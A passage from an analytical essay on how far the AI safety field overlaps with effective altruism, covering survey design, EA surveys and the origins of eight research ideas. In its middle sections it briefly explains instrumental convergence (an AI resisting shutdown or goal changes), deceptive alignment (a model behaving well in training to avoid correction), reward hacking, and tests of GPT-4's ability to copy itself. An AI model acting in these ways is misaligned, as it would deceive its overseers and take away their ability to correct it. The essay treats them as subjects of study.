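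McAleese counted only people at organizations known for AI safety. A researcher at CHAI, Stuart Russell's center, objected that many academics work on safety without calling it that or belonging to such an organization, and that several Chinese groups were missing. McAleese had counted 10 people at CHAI itself, and the researcher thought 18 was closer. He had also counted only 40 technical staff at Anthropic. Other errors made his count too high. Apart Research, a small nonprofit, appears in his list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. He also counted 25 people at a Cambridge center, where an employee guessed that only about a quarter of the work was relevant. The omissions are probably larger than the overcounts.

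They also matter more, because academics and company staff are probably less likely than nonprofit staff to have come through EA. Suppose half of the 1,100 consider themselves effective altruists, but only 5 percent of the roughly 4,100 people who wrote safety papers for the main conferences in 2025 do. If nobody is in both groups, the EA share of the two combined is about 15 percent.

### What a good survey would ask

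To pick people at random, a survey team would first need a list of names from staff pages, conference papers, and company and government safety teams. If the population really were 1,100, replies from 285 randomly chosen people would give a margin of error of about five percentage points.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and separated safety researchers, academics and people in industry, a division worth copying. But participants needed graduate coursework or a year's professional experience in machine learning, which would exclude many of the 500 people in policy and advocacy.

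An existing register of people interested in reducing AI risk would be a poor substitute for a random sample. The EA Forum post *Fill out this census* invites them to submit their names, email addresses and career histories, which the organizers share with employers in the field. Since 2026 the organizers have collected this information through 80,000 Hours. People looking for work have more reason to join than those with secure jobs. Nobody can answer anonymously, and applicants may shape their answers to please an employer.

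The survey could use the same questions about identity and EA activity that training programs could ask their applicants. The survey team should also ask whether people ever considered themselves effective altruists, and whether they agree with EA's main ideas when these are described without naming EA. Asking about job type, seniority and source of salary would show whether the answers differ between groups, such as junior researchers and the directors who hire them.

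Some people would have reasons to lie. Admitting to the label could hurt someone who deals with the Trump administration, and rejecting it might feel risky to someone who hopes for a Coefficient Giving grant. Survey researchers have a way around this. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what any single yes means, but if a share *y* of all respondents say yes, the true share is about

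2*y* − 1

If 60 percent say yes, about 20 percent are effective altruists. The method protects people who want to hide the label, but it doesn't stop others from claiming it falsely. It also more than doubles the margin of error in this example, so it needs a larger sample.

### What EA's own surveys found

The most relevant survey is also one of the smallest. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed AI safety experts for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run EA's community-building organizations. They sent questions to 54 experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and MIRI, and 19 replied. They reported that a majority of respondents thought most EA-branded organizations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand.

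Most respondents also thought that engaging with EA generally improved people's safety work, through sounder reasoning and better priorities. Someone can value EA's influence and still think its name does harm. Respondents also mentioned problems besides the name, such as EA steering promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. Only 14 people rated the overall effect, and the Centre's staff warned that they were less likely to know experts who thought EA made safety work worse.

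The thirteen experts who guessed how colleagues outside EA viewed the movement were evenly split between favorable and unfavorable, with several neutral answers. People working on governance agreed much more strongly than technical researchers that the field should include many more people from outside EA. That makes sense if an EA reputation does more harm in politics than in a laboratory, but each group had only about ten people.

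The organizers also surveyed the people they had invited to the forum, and 41 of 45 replied. The guest list included Alexander Berger, Oliver Habryka, Will MacAskill and BlueDot's Dewi Erwan. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.7 for including many more people in AI safety who are not into EA, 5.4 for doing most AI safety outreach without EA ideas, and 4.6 for making some EA principles a core part of the field. Answers to the last statement varied widely. One respondent disliked rebranding because they thought EA should own its history, including the FTX scandal.

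In a separate anonymous survey, the organizers asked the same 45 people how much their organizations ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), the average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. This is rare evidence that a funder's influence goes beyond providing money, but only 23 people answered. Several of those invited worked for Open Philanthropy, and many of the others ran general EA organizations, so the 4.4 average doesn't measure deference among AI safety groups.

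A year later, 25 attendees rated their agreement with the same AI safety statements in Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. They again agreed most strongly with including many more people from outside EA. Support for promoting AI safety more than other EA ideas fell by more than one point, the only statistically significant change. The organizers had chosen that year's guests with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions, so the fall may reflect a different mix of attendees.

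The newest survey of this kind, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, covers 59 attendees of a summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25 percent. The published results include no question about EA identity.

Readers disagreed about whether the 59 were representative of the field's leaders. One complained that the organizers had favored people with views common in EA and its office hubs, and guessed that such people did about 30 percent of the thinking on AI safety. Another listed five groups with different outlooks: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who study AI's social risks, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought that roughly two and a half of the five were decently represented. Using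 this guest list to estimate how many of the field's leaders are effective altruists would probably give too high a figure.

### The people who did not answer

Even with a perfect list of names, missing answers would leave a range of possible results, as they did in MATS's alumni survey. If a share *r* of those invited reply and a share *p* of the replies are yes, the true share of yes among everyone invited lies between

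*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The distance between the two is simply the share who didn't reply.

Suppose 10 of the 19 safety experts, the smallest possible majority, wanted EA-branded organizations to drop the name. The share among all 54 people would be 19 percent (10 of 54) if none of the 35 who didn't answer agreed, and 83 percent (45 of 54) if all of them did.

| Survey or question | Invited | Answered | Range left open by missing answers |
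|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experts, 2023 | 54 | 19 | 65 points |
| Safety experts on how outsiders view EA | 54 | 13 | 76 points |
| EA leaders, 2023 | 45 | 41 | 9 points |
| EA leaders on deference, anonymous | 45 | 23 | 49 points |

The same method works for averages. The average answer to the deference question would fall from 4.4 to 2.7 if the 22 leaders who skipped it had all chosen 1, and rise to 5.7 if they had all chosen 7.

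These extremes are very unlikely, because 35 experts would hardly all agree. Since 10 of the 19 respondents were in favor, at least 18 of the other 35 would also have to be in favor for there to be a majority among all 54. So the finding holds only if the people who didn't answer the survey felt about the same as those who did.

People who didn't respond may have been even keener to drop the brand, since people who dislike EA have less reason to fill in a form from the Centre for Effective Altruism. This bias would distort the results of a question about identity more. The nonrespondents would probably include many people who aren't effective altruists, so their absence would make the field look closer to EA than it is.

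By the same formula, if 30 percent of respondents called themselves effective altruists, at least 72 percent of those invited would have to reply before anyone could be certain that effective altruists were a minority. A critic of one large survey of AI researchers suggested asking fewer people, chosen at random, and paying each of them about $100. At $100 each, paying 285 people in a field of roughly 1,100 would cost $28,500, a tiny fraction of what EA donors spend on the field.

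### AE Studio's two surveys

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on less popular approaches to alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists in the largest direct comparison of the two groups. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The researchers came from organizations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood and METR, and about 80 percent had funding for their work.

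Men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among the researchers and by about 2 to 1 among the effective altruists. About 55 percent of the researchers and 80 percent of the effective altruists described themselves as politically progressive. Most of the researchers were under 30, while most of the effective altruists were over 30.

None of this shows how many alignment researchers are effective altruists, because AE Studio intended its EA survey for people who did not work on technical alignment. Someone in both groups was supposed to take only the researchers' survey. The company later noted that the two groups gave very different answers about how involved they were in alignment, and took this as strong evidence that it had reached separate samples. The samples were separate, but the survey design would have separated them even if every alignment researcher were an effective altruist.

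AE Studio also found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so alignment researchers who read neither site were unlikely to see the survey. The EA Survey, a large questionnaire for people in the movement, illustrates how much recruitment can affect results. In 2024, 15.8 percent of its respondents said they had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, but the figure fell to 11.5 percent when the analysts excluded everyone who had reached the questionnaire through 80,000 Hours.

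AE Studio found a problem that affects the other surveys. It asked effective altruists to rate how promising work on AI risk was, and then to predict the EA community's average rating. They predicted 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. Leaving out technical alignment workers probably lowered the actual average, so this comparison may exaggerate the error. Even so, if people can misjudge their own community, their estimates of what colleagues outside it think are weak evidence, and the 13 experts in the 2023 survey were asked for that kind of estimate.

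### Accepting the ideas but not the label

An edition of the EA Survey from before FTX collapsed asked respondents whether they broadly subscribed to the basic ideas of effective altruism, and whether they could "however loosely" be described as effective altruists. Of 2,884 people who said yes to the first question, 302, or about 10 percent, said no to the second.

| | Accepted the label | Refused the label |
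|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,582 | 302 |
| Had signed the Giving What We Can pledge | 33% | 5% |
| Belonged to a local EA group | 33% | 7% |
| Volunteered for an EA cause | 32% | 14% |
| Ranked AI risk as the top cause | 16% | 9% |

People who identified as effective altruists tended to be more active in EA, but the correlation was imperfect. Most people who accepted the label had not taken the pledge, and some who rejected it had. The wording of the question also affected the answers. One reader felt only loosely attached to EA but thought other people would certainly call him an effective altruist because he volunteered regularly. Another said the question was like asking "do you identify as a good person", and he would have answered no however much he gave.

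About 440 people ranked AI first, assuming everyone answered the question about causes, and only 6 percent of them refused the label "effective altruist". At that time, people in the survey who cared most about AI were slightly more willing than others to accept the label. That may no longer be true. The survey also misses people who left EA entirely, because they stop filling it in. One reader calculated that the number of respondents fell by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2024. Some of the missing respondents may have dropped the label, but the organizers may also have reached fewer people.

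Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that engagement with EA was by far the strongest predictor of priorities among people who still responded to the survey. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risks higher, while less engaged respondents put more weight on global health, poverty and climate change. EA may persuade its most active members to worry about AI, or people who take AI safety jobs may become more active in EA because so many of their colleagues are in it.

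The earlier figures from Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks came from a list of influences that respondents chose from. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports answers to an open question in which 329 people named their top four influences without a list. Sixty percent named a program or organization that Asya's own grantmaking team was funding. University groups came first with 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 percent. About 36 percent had chosen 80,000 Hours from the list, so providing a list nearly doubled its share but hardly changed that of university groups.

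Like the answers from the list, these measure influence rather than membership. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, was given a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He later received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, went through MATS and started Apollo Research. EA money and programs helped him, but an outsider can't tell from that whether he considers himself an effective altruist. The newspaper counts of pledge signers at Anthropic have a similar weakness.

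### People who dropped the label

Matt Reardon, himself an effective altruist, wrote in 2025 that people who used to call themselves effective altruists now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety. He wrote that the shift felt to insiders more like a "tidal wave" than a trend. He thought they wanted to build organizations and political alliances too large for a niche moral movement. He also suspected that some wanted to escape the past after FTX collapsed.

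He illustrated the change with what he said was a fictionalized account of a retreat held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Three or four of the 25 participants were vegetarian or vegan, while before 2023 he would have expected about 70 percent to be. A talk on earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate more) drew polite nods and beginners' questions. Nearly all the other sessions were about AI.

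Reardon accepts that a neutral name can help people build broad alliances, but he fears that people who stop comparing AI with other causes will lose sight of why they chose it. He had met several graduates of BlueDot's course who seemed not to know that anyone worried about AI causing human extinction. One reader described how the same thing could happen to an organization. It hires outsiders for their expertise, its culture shifts a little, and the staff who care most about extinction leave. After a few rounds of this, the organization has the influence it sought, but its remaining staff no longer want to use it to prevent extinction.

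This account is the impression of someone who regrets the change, and it offers no counts, but it fits the 2023 experts' advice to drop the brand. It also describes two processes that would look the same in a simple survey. Some effective altruists are changing what they call themselves while keeping their beliefs, and people who never held those beliefs are joining the field.

If half of an organization's 20 staff call themselves effective altruists, that share could fall to 25 percent in two ways: five of the ten could drop the label, or the organization could hire 20 people from outside EA. In the first case the same 20 people still choose the research and hire their successors, while in the second, three-quarters of the staff have never belonged to the movement. Asking everyone whether they had ever considered themselves effective altruists would distinguish the two, because 50 percent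 would say yes in the first case and 25 percent in the second.

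## Where the field's core research ideas came from

AI safety researchers who don't identify as effective altruists may still work on questions that effective altruists made prominent. Eight ideas shape much of today's AI safety research. One came mainly from EA-funded work and one from the rationalist community, while the other six came from academics, companies or some mixture of groups. Funders can decide which ideas grow without having invented them, so these origins don't settle whether the ideas are independent of EA.

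### How to trace an idea

Tracing an idea's origin starts with the earliest text that a researcher today would recognize as stating it. The author's employer and funder at the time matter more than anything the author did later. Paul Christiano, for example, is listed under UC Berkeley on a 2016 paper and under OpenAI on a 2017 one, and he later founded a nonprofit and worked for the US government. Going by his later jobs would misclassify both papers.

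The next step is to look for an earlier version of the idea from outside the field. A resemblance proves little, since two people can have the same idea independently, but the link is firm if the later authors say they followed the earlier ones. The last step is to check who uses the idea now, because an idea whose origin was tied to EA may have no current tie to it.

### Two ideas older than effective altruism

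Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Omohundro (2008) first stated it clearly in *The Basic AI Drives*. Suppose a system always takes whatever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that being destroyed would lead to fewer paperclips, it has a reason to prevent that. It has the same reason to stop anyone from changing its goal and to acquire more resources. The argument works equally well for almost any other goal.

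Steve Omohundro, who worked at Self-Aware Systems, a small company in Palo Alto, posted "The Basic AI Drives" in November 2007, before EA existed. But rationalists were involved early. In a talk at a 2008 workshop, Omohundro said he had added to the paper after comments from people in the room, particularly Carl Shulman. In 2010, Shulman wrote a paper on the drives for MIRI, according to the EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*. Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, refined the argument in 2012 and gave it its present name, instrumental convergence.

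A reward is misspecified when developers reward a system for something slightly different from what they want. The system then pursues what they reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. If they reward it only for moving a box, it might knock over a vase on the way. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else the robot shouldn't damage.

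"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors, three from Google Brain and the others from Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes its work from that of the "futurist community", including Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research it describes as more philosophical and rarely applied to modern machine learning. It also says that people can discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence.

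The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the problem in 1960, warning that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes another passage from the same essay, on how the danger of machines becoming dominant gets closer as they become more capable. The 2016 paper also cites a paper from more than 20 years earlier that urged computer scientists to formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people.

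Roytburg and Miller nevertheless say that EA heavily influenced the field's direction. They match reward hacking, one of the 2016 paper's five problems, to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive machines, but they show only a resemblance and don't measure influence. Wiener's warning resembles reward hacking at least as closely, and he wrote it half a century before EA began.

### Three ideas from company laboratories

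People often recognize good behavior that they couldn't define in advance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train AI systems. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The first system then trains to earn high scores, while the person keeps comparing new clips. If the two clips score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

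e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Chess ratings use the same kind of formula to predict who will win a game. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was written mostly by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. It lists ten earlier works on learning from human ratings or rankings, and says its basic approach is the same as in two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014. Its contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks and far less human effort. Stephen McAleese therefore gives OpenAI too much credit when he describes it as the inventor of training from human feedback.

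The paper thanks the two companies for their support and names no outside funder. But Open Philanthropy had awarded OpenAI its $30 million grant a few months earlier, and had disclosed that its own technical advisers included Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Each can attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge has to check only that step. The method depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. In a small test, a program acted as the judge and tried to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two debaters chose them.

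Three researchers at OpenAI wrote "AI Safety via Debate". They drew partly on complexity theory, where computer scientists had studied since the 1980s how a weak checker can verify the claims of a much stronger machine. They also had a connection to EA, since they thank participants in a January 2018 retreat run by the Future of Humanity Institute.

A serious flaw in the original proposal was that the number of steps an honest debater needs might grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which that number grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest debater can take exponentially many steps. For a problem of size 50, exponential growth could mean 2^50 steps, or about a quadrillion, while polynomial growth could mean 50^3, or 125,000. All three researchers were at Google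 DeepMind.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out the research program in 2020. In a model that classifies images, they found units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, all feeding into a unit that detects cars. Academics had studied what individual units respond to for years, including Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal in 2009, but Olah's team wanted to trace how the units work together.

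### Three ideas from rationalist and EA organizations

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well during training only to avoid correction. A model might learn a goal that differs from its developers' and predict that they will change the goal if they notice. It would then do what they want until it is deployed, and pursue its own goal afterward. One co-author, Scott Garrabrant, worked at MIRI, and Hubinger joined its staff that year. They published the argument in a paper and as a series of posts on the rationalists' AI Alignment Forum.

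In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had described a machine that cooperates until it is powerful enough to stop, and economists have long studied employees who behave only when the boss is watching. Hubinger's team added an explanation of how ordinary training could produce such a machine by accident.

Tests for dangerous capabilities assess what harm a model could do, whether or not it is likely to do it. ARC Evals, which became METR, was among the first to run them on a leading model. In early 2023, it tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. Open Philanthropy funded its parent organization. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors from several companies and nonprofits made the general case for such tests.

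A drug company had already done something similar. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had reversed a program designed to avoid toxic molecules. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. But they were testing a specialized tool, while ARC Evals was looking for unexpected abilities in a general one.

The last of the eight ideas is that a company should commit in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach certain levels of capability. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, borrowing its structure from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ARC Evals published a general template the same month, and Holden Karnofsky, who was advising it, promoted the idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies by May 2024, and California passed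 a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish one.

### Classifying the eight ideas

The table classifies each idea by the people who put it into the form researchers use today and by anyone whose work they say they built on. "Mixed" means no single group can claim the idea.

| Idea | First clear statement | Where the authors worked | Earlier version from outside | Main users now | Placement |
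|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Omohundro, 2008 | His own small company | Not established | Nonprofits, philosophers | Mixed: independent and rationalist |
| Misspecified rewards | Wiener, 1960 | MIT | It is the outside version | Companies, academics | Academic |
| Learning from human preferences | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Academic papers from 2011 on | Nearly every AI company | Mixed: academic and company |
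| Debate | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI | Complexity theory | Google DeepMind, government institutes | Mixed: company and EA |
| Deceptive alignment | Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | MIRI and elsewhere | Economics, in part | Nonprofits, AI companies | Rationalist |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Olah and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | Academic work on single units | Companies, academics | Company |
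| Tests for dangerous capabilities | ARC Evals and Shevlane, 2023 | EA-funded nonprofit, Google DeepMind | Drug research, computer security | Governments, companies, nonprofits | EA |
| Policies tied to capability levels | Anthropic and ARC Evals, 2023 | Anthropic, EA-funded nonprofit | Biosafety levels | Companies, lawmakers | Mixed: company and EA |

Debate is hard to classify because OpenAI was then a nonprofit receiving about $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder. The funding alone doesn't make debate an EA idea, since by that standard OpenAI's work on video games and robot hands would be EA work too. A better reason to call it one is that debate was meant to help people supervise systems too capable for them to supervise unaided. No company was selling such a system in 2018, so there was little commercial reason to prepare for one. The researchers who proposed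 debate belonged to a circle that expected such systems, and two of them had advised Open Philanthropy. But they were also OpenAI employees using tools from computer science, so it would be wrong to call debate simply an EA idea.

Capability-based policies are hard to classify for a different reason. Only a company can adopt one, and Anthropic chose its own thresholds and can rewrite them, which is a good argument for classifying the idea as "company". But a nonprofit that depended on EA money worked out the version that other companies could copy, and one of EA's best-known figures argued for it in public, so leaving EA out would omit who did much of the persuading.

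EA would have three of the eight ideas if both moved to the EA column and one if both moved to the company column, so it does not account for most of the eight under any reasonable placement. The broad count gives a quite different result. It treats the papers of 2016, 2017 and 2018 as EA-linked because Amodei, who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, co-wrote all three.

The list is also biased toward success, since all eight ideas caught on. A list of everything researchers proposed in the same years might include many more EA projects that had little influence.

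### What studies of the literature have measured

In the best-known academic account, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues give EA a much larger role. They argue that ideas from EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk are "foundational" to the field. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine it in online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, these activities reinforce one another, as when a student reads the forums, chooses a career on their advice, writes papers for the same readers and takes the ideas to a company or government.

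That matches the way many people have entered the field, but it is an interpretation of a community's practices, not a count. The paper's stated aim is to describe this community in depth, without exploring parallel ones in the same way. This approach can show that EA ideas circulate widely among people close to EA, but not how many safety researchers belong to the group.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also says that people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual system outside the universities. It suggests they escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

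Roytburg and Miller tested for insularity by mapping coauthorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of coauthor links stayed within safety or within ethics. By a rough calculation from their figures, random pairing would have given about 51 percent, so the separation is real. But the 83.1 percent figure slightly overstates it. Among links that involve a safety author, 26.5 percent lead to an ethics author.

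Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers in the coauthorship network. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many coauthors, rather than from any quarrel between the fields.

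Two fields can become more alike even while working separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers with those of 1,780 AI safety papers. It used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar numbers. The ethics and safety papers have grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike.

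Their reading of the papers supports the view that the two fields have partly converged. Researchers in both now worry about unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance, and recent ethics papers include mathematical work on mechanistic interpretability. But ethics researchers have written little about some of AI safety's more distinctive subjects, such as AI systems that improve themselves and "mesa-optimization", the name Hubinger's team gave to a trained model that pursues its own goals. So the ideas that have spread furthest are those that don't require believing in a future superintelligence.

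Neither comparison can show EA's influence, because neither matched papers to funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they collected papers from an earlier review, individual researchers and 35 organizations, including MIRI, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Future of Humanity Institute. These organizations probably make the sample closer to EA than academic safety research as a whole. But they also left out blog posts, where rationalists develop many of their ideas.

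A broader definition of AI safety would shrink EA's share of the field's ideas, as it does EA's share of the funding. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues for the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It observes that safety researchers tend to talk more narrowly, about catastrophes from future systems. The simple definition would include research on bias and privacy, most of which developed without EA.

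### Did EA money choose which ideas grew?

The argument that EA shaped the field's core ideas is that its donors selected which ones to fund. Suppose researchers have 50 ideas and a single donor pays for ten. Ten years later, those ten have a literature, job openings and students trained to work on them, while the other 40 have a few forgotten papers. The donor has chosen the field's agenda without inventing any of the ideas or giving orders. EA donors were in roughly that position for much of the 2010s. EA leaders also admitted in 2023 that their organizations deferred a good deal to Open Philanthropy when setting priorities.

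Critics think EA funding also drew in researchers who had no interest in EA. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester doing research instead of teaching. She said they saw it as just another grant and didn't look into the ideology behind it. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that carried her paper, described a deliberate effort to "change the course of science". Both made these claims in an interview, and neither compared what the professors studied before and after the grants.

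The timing of the field's growth fits the critics' case but doesn't prove it. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in research activity from 2015, the year Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety. That funding could have caused the increase, but so could the rapid improvement in neural networks at the time or Bostrom's book, published in 2014.

MIRI's history shows that funding can sustain a research idea without making others find it useful. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for years, but MIRI's main research program never became a standard method at AI companies, and MIRI eventually gave it up. By contrast, learning from human preferences spread to nearly every company because it turned models into products people would pay for.

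People who think the ideas have outgrown EA point to their adoption by companies and governments. Debate seems a good example, and Google DeepMind has published research on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), co-written by Geoffrey Irving, then at Britain's AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer could use debate in a structured argument that a system is safe. Australia's AI Safety Institute collaborated on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), with funding from the Australian industry department. The British and Australian governments could still fund research on debate if Coefficient Giving closed.

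But Irving co-wrote the original proposal at OpenAI, the improved version at Google DeepMind and the safety case in Britain. The Australian paper cites at least six works that he helped write. He now runs Resolution, which gets money from Coefficient Giving, EA's largest funder. One researcher seems to have taken debate with him from job to job, so a count of the four or five institutions involved probably overstates how independently it has spread. The Australian project is the best evidence that debate can get public money without him.

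The claim that the field's ideas have outgrown EA is strongest for ideas that companies have their own reasons to pursue. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach, to help governments and philanthropists see what companies might neglect. It found no papers, or almost none, on some approaches, such as building small models with deliberate flaws to study them. Companies have since published more on such models, so the list of gaps is out of date. The reasoning behind it still holds, though, because an outside donor has the most influence over research that nobody can sell.

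By that reasoning, research on training from human preferences and mechanistic interpretability could now continue without EA money. Research on deceptive alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities would be less secure without it, because Silva found very few papers on either at the main conferences. Governments pay for some of the testing, but several of the nonprofits that do the rest still have EA donors.

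### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

If EA funders set the agenda, the number of papers on a topic should rise a year or two after EA grants for it and fall after the grants stop, even if few others find the results useful. If ideas spread on their merits, the number should track their adoption by companies and governments, and losing a grant should make little difference.

A good first step would be to record the funders named in each paper's acknowledgements. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) did similar work on industry funding. It compared papers with industry funding, other funding and no funding, and found that the industry-funded ones were cited more but were also more insular. The same comparison for EA money would show whether EA-funded researchers mostly cite one another. It wouldn't show that the money caused this, since donors may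 choose people who were already insular.

FTX's collapse comes closer to an experiment, because its grants stopped for reasons unrelated to the research. Topics that lost FTX money need to be compared with similar topics that never had any, because ChatGPT appeared in the same month and interest in nearly every AI topic jumped. Suppose the topics that lost money went from 40 papers a year to 50, while the others went from 40 to 70. The 20-paper gap would suggest that losing the grants slowed the research, even though the number of papers grew.

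The best test of a funder's influence on the research agenda would be to track the applicants it rejected. A funder that scores proposals could compare the people just above its cutoff with those just below, who should be about equally able. The funder had a large effect if most of the rejected researchers changed subject, and little effect if most found other money and pursued the same ideas. Coefficient Giving could run this study from its own records and could let outside researchers do the analysis.
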